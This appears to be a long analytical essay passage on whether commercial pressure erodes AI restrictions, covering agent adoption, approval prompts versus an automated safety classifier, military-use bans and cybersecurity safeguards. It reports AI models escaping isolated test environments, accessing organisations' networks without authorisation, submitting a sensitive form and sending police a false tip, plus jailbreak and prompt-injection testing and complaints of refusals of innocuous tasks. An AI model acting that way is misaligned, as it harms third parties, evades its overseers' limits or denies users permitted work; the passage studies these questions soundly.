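Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, put figures on the choice. He compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. Output in Agent World is

*Y* = *K*^α [*A*(*H* + *ωN*)]^(1−α)

where *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of *ω* people, somewhere between one and ten, and *α*, the weight on capital, is 0.35. In Tool World *N* is zero. AI raises output there only by helping human researchers to improve technology, and it makes each of them between 10% and 90% more productive.

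Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points, though the median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raised that average. Compounding the two median growth rates gives a ratio of about 1.7. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

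These large numbers depend heavily on Sytsma's assumptions. He calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as limited by the size of the human population. He also assumes that agents are safe, that they can replace any worker perfectly, and that nobody resists the change. Tool World contains only narrow systems, whereas Agent World may contain artificial general intelligence, so the comparison combines the effect of letting AI act with the effect of having much better AI. Karnofsky had in mind a system that fits neither world, an AI as capable as Sytsma's agents that only gives advice.

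The model does give a reason to think a halfway policy might come under pressure. The economy grew only slightly faster than Tool World when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, and the largest gains came when agents did at least 90% of the research.

Sytsma also estimated that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output to make up for the lost growth. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. He considers this threshold fairly modest. If a catastrophe would cost as much as a hundred years of output, avoiding a 3% chance of one would be enough. The threshold covers only the years to 2045, and it rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's output if the growth gap persists after that. However, companies make this choice, not a planner, and each considers only the risk it bears itself.

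### How the prediction has fared

Gwern was right that developers would want to build agents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and *If Anyone Builds It* lists similar announcements from Microsoft, Google and xAI. In programming, customers have wanted agents too. By August 2026, Claude Code's default setting no longer required users to approve each step.

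Agents are much less common outside software development. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, with data up to early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the times agents used an outside program through Anthropic's public API. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

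Even programmers mostly used their agents in short bursts. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time, and this hardly changed. Only the longest one in a thousand stretches grew quickly, from less than 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Anthropic profits when people use its agents more, but if it is right, users go without some of the usefulness available to them, at least for a while.

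The study covers one company's products, and it counts uses of outside programs rather than hours of work. A programming agent may open files and run tests hundreds of times in one task, which would exaggerate programming's share. A low figure for finance also doesn't mean that financial firms have chosen AI that only advises. Some may not use AI much, and others may be about to buy agents. Anthropic called this period the "early days of agent adoption", and the study can't show whether these firms are just adopting agents late or will continue to prefer advice.

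Agents plausibly spread first in programming because mistakes in code are comparatively easy to catch and undo. A programmer can test a change before releasing it and restore the old version if it fails. A bank can't always recover a payment, and a doctor can't take back a drug the patient has swallowed. If this is the main reason, agents should spread more slowly where errors are harder to reverse, even if they would save just as much time there.

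Google Maps was Karnofsky's original example of a tool, and people still do the driving. Gwern argues that it may nevertheless have become a "secret agent", because so many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, and because Google presumably tests versions on its users to see which they use most. This is a reasonable warning about how much influence advice can have. But if software counts as an agent whenever many people follow its advice, no successful tool could count against the prediction that AIs that only advise will lose to AIs that act.

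Even if agents replaced tools in every line of work, that would end only one restriction, the rule that AI may not act at all. The superset proof doesn't show that the other restrictions would fail too. It could be extended to them, since an agent with fewer limits can do everything a more limited agent can, but it would still allow the two to tie and would leave out the harm that errors cause. Removing a limit can also bring very little benefit when an agent rarely runs up against it.

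Suppose the insurance company's agent now prepares and pays claims, at 6 minutes each, but a person must still spend 6 minutes reviewing any payment above $5,000. If one claim in twenty is that large, the average claim takes 6.3 minutes. Ending the review of every claim doubled the company's speed, but dropping this last rule would make it only 5% faster. At $100 a claim, dropping the rule would be profitable only if the errors it catches, which are in the company's largest payments, cost less than about $5 per claim, averaged over all claims.

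## What became of isolation and step-by-step approval in deployed AI?

A developer can let an AI system act but still keep it off the internet or make it ask a person before each step. Most AI products now connect to the internet, and coding agents increasingly run commands without asking. But neither change clearly shows developers abandoning these restrictions in the way the argument predicts.

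### Connecting products to the internet

GPT-3, the language model to which OpenAI began selling access in 2020, took in text and returned text. It could not look anything up, so it had no information about events after its training data ended. In December 2021 OpenAI researchers presented WebGPT, an experimental version that could search the web and follow links. They wanted more accurate answers, with sources that a reader could check. They thought the danger was very low, because the model could not fill in forms or edit pages and was far too weak to find a way around those limits. They added that giving more capable models the same access should carry a higher burden of proof.

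Internet access soon became a selling point. Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine in February 2023, and in March OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT read web pages, run calculations and use services such as the travel site Expedia. OpenAI explained that without such tools, a language model could only produce text, and its information was out of date and the same for every user. The browsing plugin could fetch pages but could not submit anything to them, a limit OpenAI chose partly for safety.

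Later products dropped that limit. In October 2024 Anthropic released a trial version of "computer use", which let Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser in much the same way and could fill in forms or order groceries. Both companies said that a model able to use software made for people could take on many tasks. Anthropic also cited safety, saying it preferred to meet the problems while its models were still fairly weak.

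This is weak evidence that people abandon restrictions, because developers never had a rule that products must stay offline. The early models lacked internet access mainly because nobody had built it yet.

OpenAI launched its coding agent, Codex, in May 2025 with internet access switched off while it worked on a task. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI let users switch access on so that Codex could install software packages or run tests that needed online resources. Access stayed off by default, and users who turned it on could limit Codex to a list of approved sites. The pressure to make Codex more useful ended the original restriction, but OpenAI replaced it with a looser one.

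Developers have occasionally reduced their systems' access too. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's browsing feature in July 2023 because it sometimes reproduced the full text of a page on request, which the company thought unfair to the page's owner. OpenAI restored the feature in September.

### Isolation in testing

The case for isolation is stronger in testing. To learn whether a model could break into computer networks, testers commonly switch off the safeguards used in the released version and have the model attack a simulated network. A model without those safeguards should not be able to reach a real network.

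In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident led Anthropic to audit its own tests, according to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The audit of about 141,000 test runs found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' networks.

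A fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as serious.

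These incidents are not evidence of usefulness pressure, because nobody had decided that isolation was too much trouble. But they show that counting restrictions from written instructions can give the wrong answer. Anyone who relied on the test's instructions in January would have wrongly recorded the model as isolated.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in its cybersecurity tests. This access was standard when it tested Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests.

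Anthropic tightened its own rules in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. These included submitting a sensitive form. Five years earlier, the WebGPT researchers had kept their model from using forms. In one case Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

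Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It had already cut internet access for some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, and it then extended the cut to all its internal evaluations. Europa Press quotes the company as saying the cut would last until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring could stop such behaviour.

A developer tightened this restriction to its own disadvantage. A test of a model's online research, for example, is less realistic without the live web. Other measures from the same months also burdened developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outbound internet traffic when it tightened access to its systems. OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if they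 can't resolve the alert in that time.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the reassigned engineering teams had to meet security targets before returning to their old work. Both companies paused some training and releases, but neither stopped developing new models.

As of early December, there seem to be no reports that Anthropic has restored internet access to its evaluations. But two months is a short time, and the company presented the cut as temporary from the start. If access returns once the monitoring works, Anthropic will have substituted monitoring for isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one possible replacement, an automated check that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the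 task and alerts a person.

Usefulness pressure is probably weaker on tests than on products, because customers can't tell whether a company runs its tests offline. The internet cutoff also did not apply to the agents Anthropic sells.

### How users loosened the approval rule

There is more data on the other limit, human approval of each command. Anthropic can see from its records whether Claude Code users keep approval prompts on, and it has published figures on this twice in 2026.

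Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different levels of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

Some of this doubling probably reflects people's growing trust as they gain experience, but some may reflect which people kept using the tool. A person who gave up after 30 sessions appears only in the first figure. Anyone who had reached 750 by the time the study appeared had averaged about five sessions a day, and such heavy users may have disliked the prompts from the beginning. Manual approval was also the default, so some of the rise, as Anthropic points out, may just be people changing the setting to suit themselves.

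Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more. People with around 10 sessions stopped Claude Code while it was working in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in supervision, with beginners approving each action beforehand and experienced users letting the assistant work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

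Part of this increase would happen even if people paid no more attention than before. Someone who approves every step can stop the assistant by refusing a prompt, and so has less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

The reasons for interrupting matter more for safety. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had already got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. These users were clearly following the work, but stopping a dangerous command was not among the common reasons. An interruption may also come too late, since the assistant can delete a database before anyone reacts.

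From August to December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

The study also covered Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their software. There, 73% of agents' actions appeared to involve a person, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Claude classified these actions too, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions involving a person are probably lower.

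By June 2026 many Claude Code users had turned off at least some of the approval prompts. Anthropic reported in August that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing certain commands without a prompt, often so broad that it allowed almost anything. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

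So users had begun to abandon the restriction before Anthropic changed the default. Some switched it off, and others kept it on but approved whatever appeared. The second group is some evidence that programmers silently lapse in the way Sotala and Yampolskiy feared doctors would.

### The check that replaced the prompts

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action before Claude Code carries it out. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own working environment. After a block, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

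For some users the new default is stricter than what they had. Auto mode ignores standing rules that are broad enough to let any command through. The classifier should also never approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant approval prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included at least one block.

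Users who had fixed a different default kept it, however. People who had already turned off every check could therefore carry on without any.

Anthropic's best evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing programming work in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

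This experiment is more informative than the 97% approval rate in ordinary use, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. In the experiment, people approved most of the dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of them early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%, a very small gain for so many interruptions.

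These testers may have been less careful than a programmer working on their own company's code, who would have to live with the damage. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual. A few trained reviewers at a company might do much better than either group.

Auto mode also lets the assistant work uninterrupted for longer, so it could attempt more dangerous commands in total. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116. At those rates, the assistant would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode for the same number to get through as under manual approval.

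Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were more likely to be flagged for trivial reasons, their share of serious harm would look smaller even if auto mode were no safer.

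Two outside firms also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 kinds of prompt injection, in which text from an outside source, such as a web page, is written to make the agent disobey its user. It made 720 attempts against each of the three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models rather than from auto mode.

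If the prompts caused the whole 25% difference in code changes, Amdahl's law implies they took up a fifth of the time needed for each change. The true figure may be lower, because the customers who shipped more had chosen auto mode themselves.

### Abandonment or substitution?

Anthropic removed the requirement that a person approve each action, and usefulness was one of its stated reasons. A prediction that this requirement would fall has therefore come true, at least for the default setting. But Anthropic replaced it with another restriction meant to catch the same dangerous commands. The new restriction interrupts people much less and, on Anthropic's evidence, catches far more of those commands.

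For the average user, Anthropic arguably dropped a check that had nearly stopped working, although catching 13.6% of dangerous commands is still better than catching none. This is less true for the minority who read the prompts carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and users can switch manual approval back on.

The case for replacing the person with a classifier is weaker if approval was also meant to prevent harms other than bad commands. A person who reads the prompts learns what the assistant is doing and can notice that the whole task is going in the wrong direction. The person is also independent of the developer. Anthropic makes both the classifier and the assistant, so a mistaken idea of what counts as dangerous could affect both. For the writers who feared an AI system that deceives its owners, replacing a person with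 more AI would be a serious loss even if the classifier caught more accidental deletions.

Another possible replacement for step-by-step approval is to have users approve a plan before work starts. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of prompts for individual actions. That doesn't prove they read the plans well, and a plan may be easier to disagree with than a command. Still, people evidently exercise judgment when they are asked less often and about something they care about. Requiring approval once per task would also reduce usefulness much less than requiring it at every step.

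Price and competition also affect how easily a substitute takes hold. Anthropic stopped charging its individual and team subscribers for the classifier's extra computation, which fits Sotala and Yampolskiy's advice to make precautions cheap. OpenAI's Codex also has an automated review mode, so a customer who wants fewer interruptions doesn't have to choose a product without checks.

All these figures for Claude Code come from Anthropic, which sells it, paid for the experiment and commissioned the outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs. Anthropic also published unflattering figures, such as the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Evidence from a single developer can show that it is possible to replace the approval rule with something that works, but not how often other developers would do so.

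### When nothing goes wrong

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) gives a less reassuring interpretation. It applies to AI companies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Engineers had found erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, NASA took the flight as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The launch schedule had slipped repeatedly, and eventually NASA stopped requiring proof that a launch was safe and instead expected people who wanted a delay to prove it was unsafe. The night before the last flight, engineers from the company that made the boosters argued against launching in such cold weather. NASA overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

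Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. A practice that breaks a safety rule comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet, which makes the next exception easier to accept. Barkett and colleagues find a similar drift at Boeing, which gradually gave a flight-control program on the 737 MAX more authority and judged each change acceptable, until two aircraft crashed. They argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift because they face intense competitive pressure and largely write and enforce their own safety rules.

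Unlike the decision rule described earlier, this process doesn't require anyone to decide that more danger is worth accepting. People's estimate of the danger falls with every month that passes without an accident, whether or not the danger has changed. Suppose an unsupervised coding agent has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious accident in each session. A user would have a 47% chance of getting through 750 sessions without one, and could easily conclude that the approval prompts had been pointless.

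Barkett and colleagues write about companies' internal safety processes, but their idea also fits how users treated approval prompts. It fits Anthropic's decision less well, because the company ran tests instead of relying on a lack of incidents. The test's standard is more troubling. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and by then the average user had mostly stopped reading them. The original rule was that a person checked every command, but a replacement could now beat the standard by catching more than about one dangerous command in seven. If Anthropic measures its next change against auto mode, though, that change will have to match a catch rate of 89%, which is much higher than the testers' rate.

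Barkett and colleagues chose the paper's three disasters (the third is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant) because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases show how drift works, not how often it leads to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and railways. That makes drift look common, but organisations also relax some rules that turn out to have been unnecessary, and those cases don't lead to public inquiries.

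Anthropic's testing record gives the idea some support. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, during which the absence of known accidents was no evidence that the isolation was working. Once the 2026 incidents came to light, however, Anthropic and the UK institute both made their testing rules stricter, whereas at NASA years of visible damage to the seals had led people to accept more damage.

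## Have limits on the sale and use of AI lasted when they cost money?

The approval prompts in Claude Code wasted users' time, but they didn't stop Anthropic from selling the product to anyone. Other limits shut out whole groups of customers or kinds of work, so they cost the developer revenue directly. Some well-documented examples are limits on military work and on access to AI that is very good at hacking.

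Developers have dropped some of these limits and kept others, but there are too few cases to estimate how often each happens. Journalists write about a limit when a company drops it or fights over it, and rarely when it stays in place without a dispute. Still, the details of each case can show whether lost money was the likely cause, or whether a new government, new evidence about the danger or a better safeguard explains the outcome equally well.

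### Two bans on military work

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then deleted "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024), which reported the deletion, pointed out that the old wording seemed to rule out any official use by the US Defense Department, and that such use would be extremely lucrative for OpenAI.

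OpenAI explained that it was rewriting the whole policy as "universal principles" that people could easily remember, The Decoder reported. According to Verdict, OpenAI also said that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old policy left unclear whether such work was allowed.

The DARPA explanation describes a plain case of usefulness pressure, because the ban stood in the way of work that OpenAI wanted to do. The rival explanations are weak here. A change of government is an unlikely cause, since the same president had been in office for three years, and neither of OpenAI's explanations was that military use had proved safer than it had thought.

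When OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, it kept a ban on using its service to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example. Its old policy already banned weapons development, so this did not replace the military ban. OpenAI's spokesperson would not say whether the ban on harming others generally ruled out military use.

In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone surveillance. After the protest, Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, an American privacy group. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* reports that the promise also ruled out other technologies meant mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them.

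Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post in which the company argued that "democracies should lead in AI development", as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*.

Google's pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance had lasted more than six and a half years when the company dropped it in 2025, and the Pentagon had money to spend throughout that time. Usefulness pressure can explain why Google wanted to drop the pledge, but not by itself why it did so then. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Donald Trump had returned to the presidency two weeks earlier, with Google's chief executive at the inauguration. The change of president may have influenced the decision, but the timing proves little. AI had also become far more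 useful to armies since 2018, so the pressure had probably grown. And because Google made the pledge to calm its staff, it would be easier to drop once fewer of them were protesting.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not lift

Anthropic had worked with the American military since June 2024 and signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

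According to a later court opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. TechRadar reported that Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused on 26 February.

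His two reasons, quoted in Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO Stands Firm Against Pentagon AI Demands*, were that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases and that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He added that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included either of the disputed uses. The second reason presumably concerns weapons, and it will weaken if the technology improves. The objection to mass surveillance will remain, since better AI would make the surveillance more thorough.

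Hegseth applied the label on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the label applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. So the refusal put two sources of revenue at risk: the Pentagon contract and whatever defence contractors would have paid to use Claude on Pentagon work. The amount contractors would have paid isn't public. Meanwhile OpenAI accepted a contract to put its models on military networks, according to BingX's *Anthropic CEO criticizes Pentagon's "supply chain risk" order blocking military contractors*.

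The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority thought the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national security work that the department considered authorised.

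The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review, and there seem to be no reports since then of either side backing down.

Usefulness pressure explains the Pentagon's original demand, since the Pentagon was a customer that wanted to use the product for more things. It doesn't explain as well why the Pentagon also penalised Anthropic for keeping the limits, because a customer who finds a product too limited normally buys another one. Penalties usually give a company a reason to keep a restriction, but Anthropic could have avoided this one by agreeing to the demand. If the California judge is right, the penalty was at least partly retaliation for what Anthropic had said, and a company could face retaliation even over a restriction that didn't make its product less useful to customers.

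Anthropic has kept both limits for nine months under this pressure. That counts against the idea that a developer will drop its limits as soon as a powerful customer insists, though Anthropic may still drop them. The limits protect less than they would if every developer had them, because the Pentagon needs only one capable supplier that will allow the two uses Anthropic refused. OpenAI's contract doesn't by itself show that OpenAI agreed to those uses.

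### From a closed release to a filtered one

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of organisations, which used it to secure important software. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

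Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from a model for which no existing safeguards were good enough to a public version in under three months. Anthropic had replaced the original restriction with another one, although the release looks like a restriction giving way to commercial pressure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for requests apparently meant to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of these safeguards lifted.

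Anthropic said in April that it hoped to release such a model generally once it had strong enough safeguards, so the original restriction was conditional. Before the June release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards across a wide range of requests, and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

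The new restriction had little effect on most customers. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including those where they were right to do so. But some customers were affected much more than others. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, so Fable 5 offered biologists very little that Opus couldn't. Security researchers also complained. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said the model refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and that Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

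Three days after the release, the American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, because researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality, so it cut everyone off. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

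Anthropic then made the safeguards stricter anyway. A retrained classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In June, then, the government put restrictions ahead of usefulness and prevailed, whereas in the military dispute the same administration wanted fewer limits.

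After that the safeguards loosened twice. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now ask about their symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

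The September release, Fable 5.1, loosened the cybersecurity safeguards. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some of the reduction came from a classifier that made fewer mistakes, but Anthropic had also begun allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities in software, though not to write code to exploit them. Anthropic didn't say how much of the reduction came from each change. The difference matters because a more accurate classifier needn't let through anything dangerous, whereas permission to look for vulnerabilities can help attackers as well as defenders.

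Both percentages are relative, so neither shows how many harmless requests the classifiers still block. Anthropic reported that the new biology classifier still generally caught harmful requests, and that testing had found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. But neither announcement gives the share of dangerous requests that got through before and after the change, so it is hard to tell whether the safeguards became better or just more lenient.

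The clearest sign of usefulness pressure is a change to a less prominent rule. In June Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, including data from customers who would otherwise have had nothing stored, so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It acknowledged that this carried "real costs for us with customers". In September it announced a replacement that would store the data on customers' own cloud systems and was due to arrive in phases from the autumn. Until it arrived, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Better technology can't explain this exemption, because Anthropic dropped the old safeguard for those customers before the new one was ready, though the gap may be short and the other safeguards still applied.

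In the same release, Anthropic made one safeguard stricter by stopping new API customers from editing Claude's earlier context while keeping the record of its thinking. People had used this technique to train rival models on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic describes such copying as a safety risk because the copies may have no safeguards. The copying also threatens Anthropic's business, so there was a commercial argument for the restriction.

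Anthropic charges for some requests that Fable refuses to answer. As of September, when a user's biology question set off the classifier, Anthropic charged for the blocked request and separately for the weaker model's answer, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The charge was meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, but it also raises costs for honest biologists.

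The most dangerous requests remain restricted. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Customer complaints and better safeguards probably both explain the loosening. Anthropic presented the September changes as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards, which is usefulness pressure. The complaints gave it a reason to spend money on more accurate classifiers, and the classifiers let it satisfy many of the people complaining without lifting every restriction. People with everyday health questions got relief first, while most professional biologists were still waiting for vetted access. If usefulness had been the only consideration,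 the biologists would have been among the first, since they had lost the most.

### One law that did both

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Usefulness pressure is a plausible cause, because companies would otherwise have had to pay for compliance immediately. But when the European Commission proposed the delay, it also argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The postponement would amount to abandoning the duties only if legislators kept repeating it.

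The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It takes away all the revenue of a company whose only product is such an app, which is the most a restriction can cost it. The company has a strong incentive to oppose the ban, but it has no power to repeal it, and few politicians would want to be seen taking its side.

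## Have other useful technologies been held back for long?

Google's pledge on weapons, the oldest AI limit described so far, lasted less than seven years, which is too short to test a claim about what happens "eventually". Other technologies have longer histories, and AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has searched those histories for cases of restraint.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to investigate. Because they searched for examples of restraint, their cases can show that it happens but not how often. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen further candidates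 that the group had not investigated, including airships, fracking and genetically modified crops.

### Three cases

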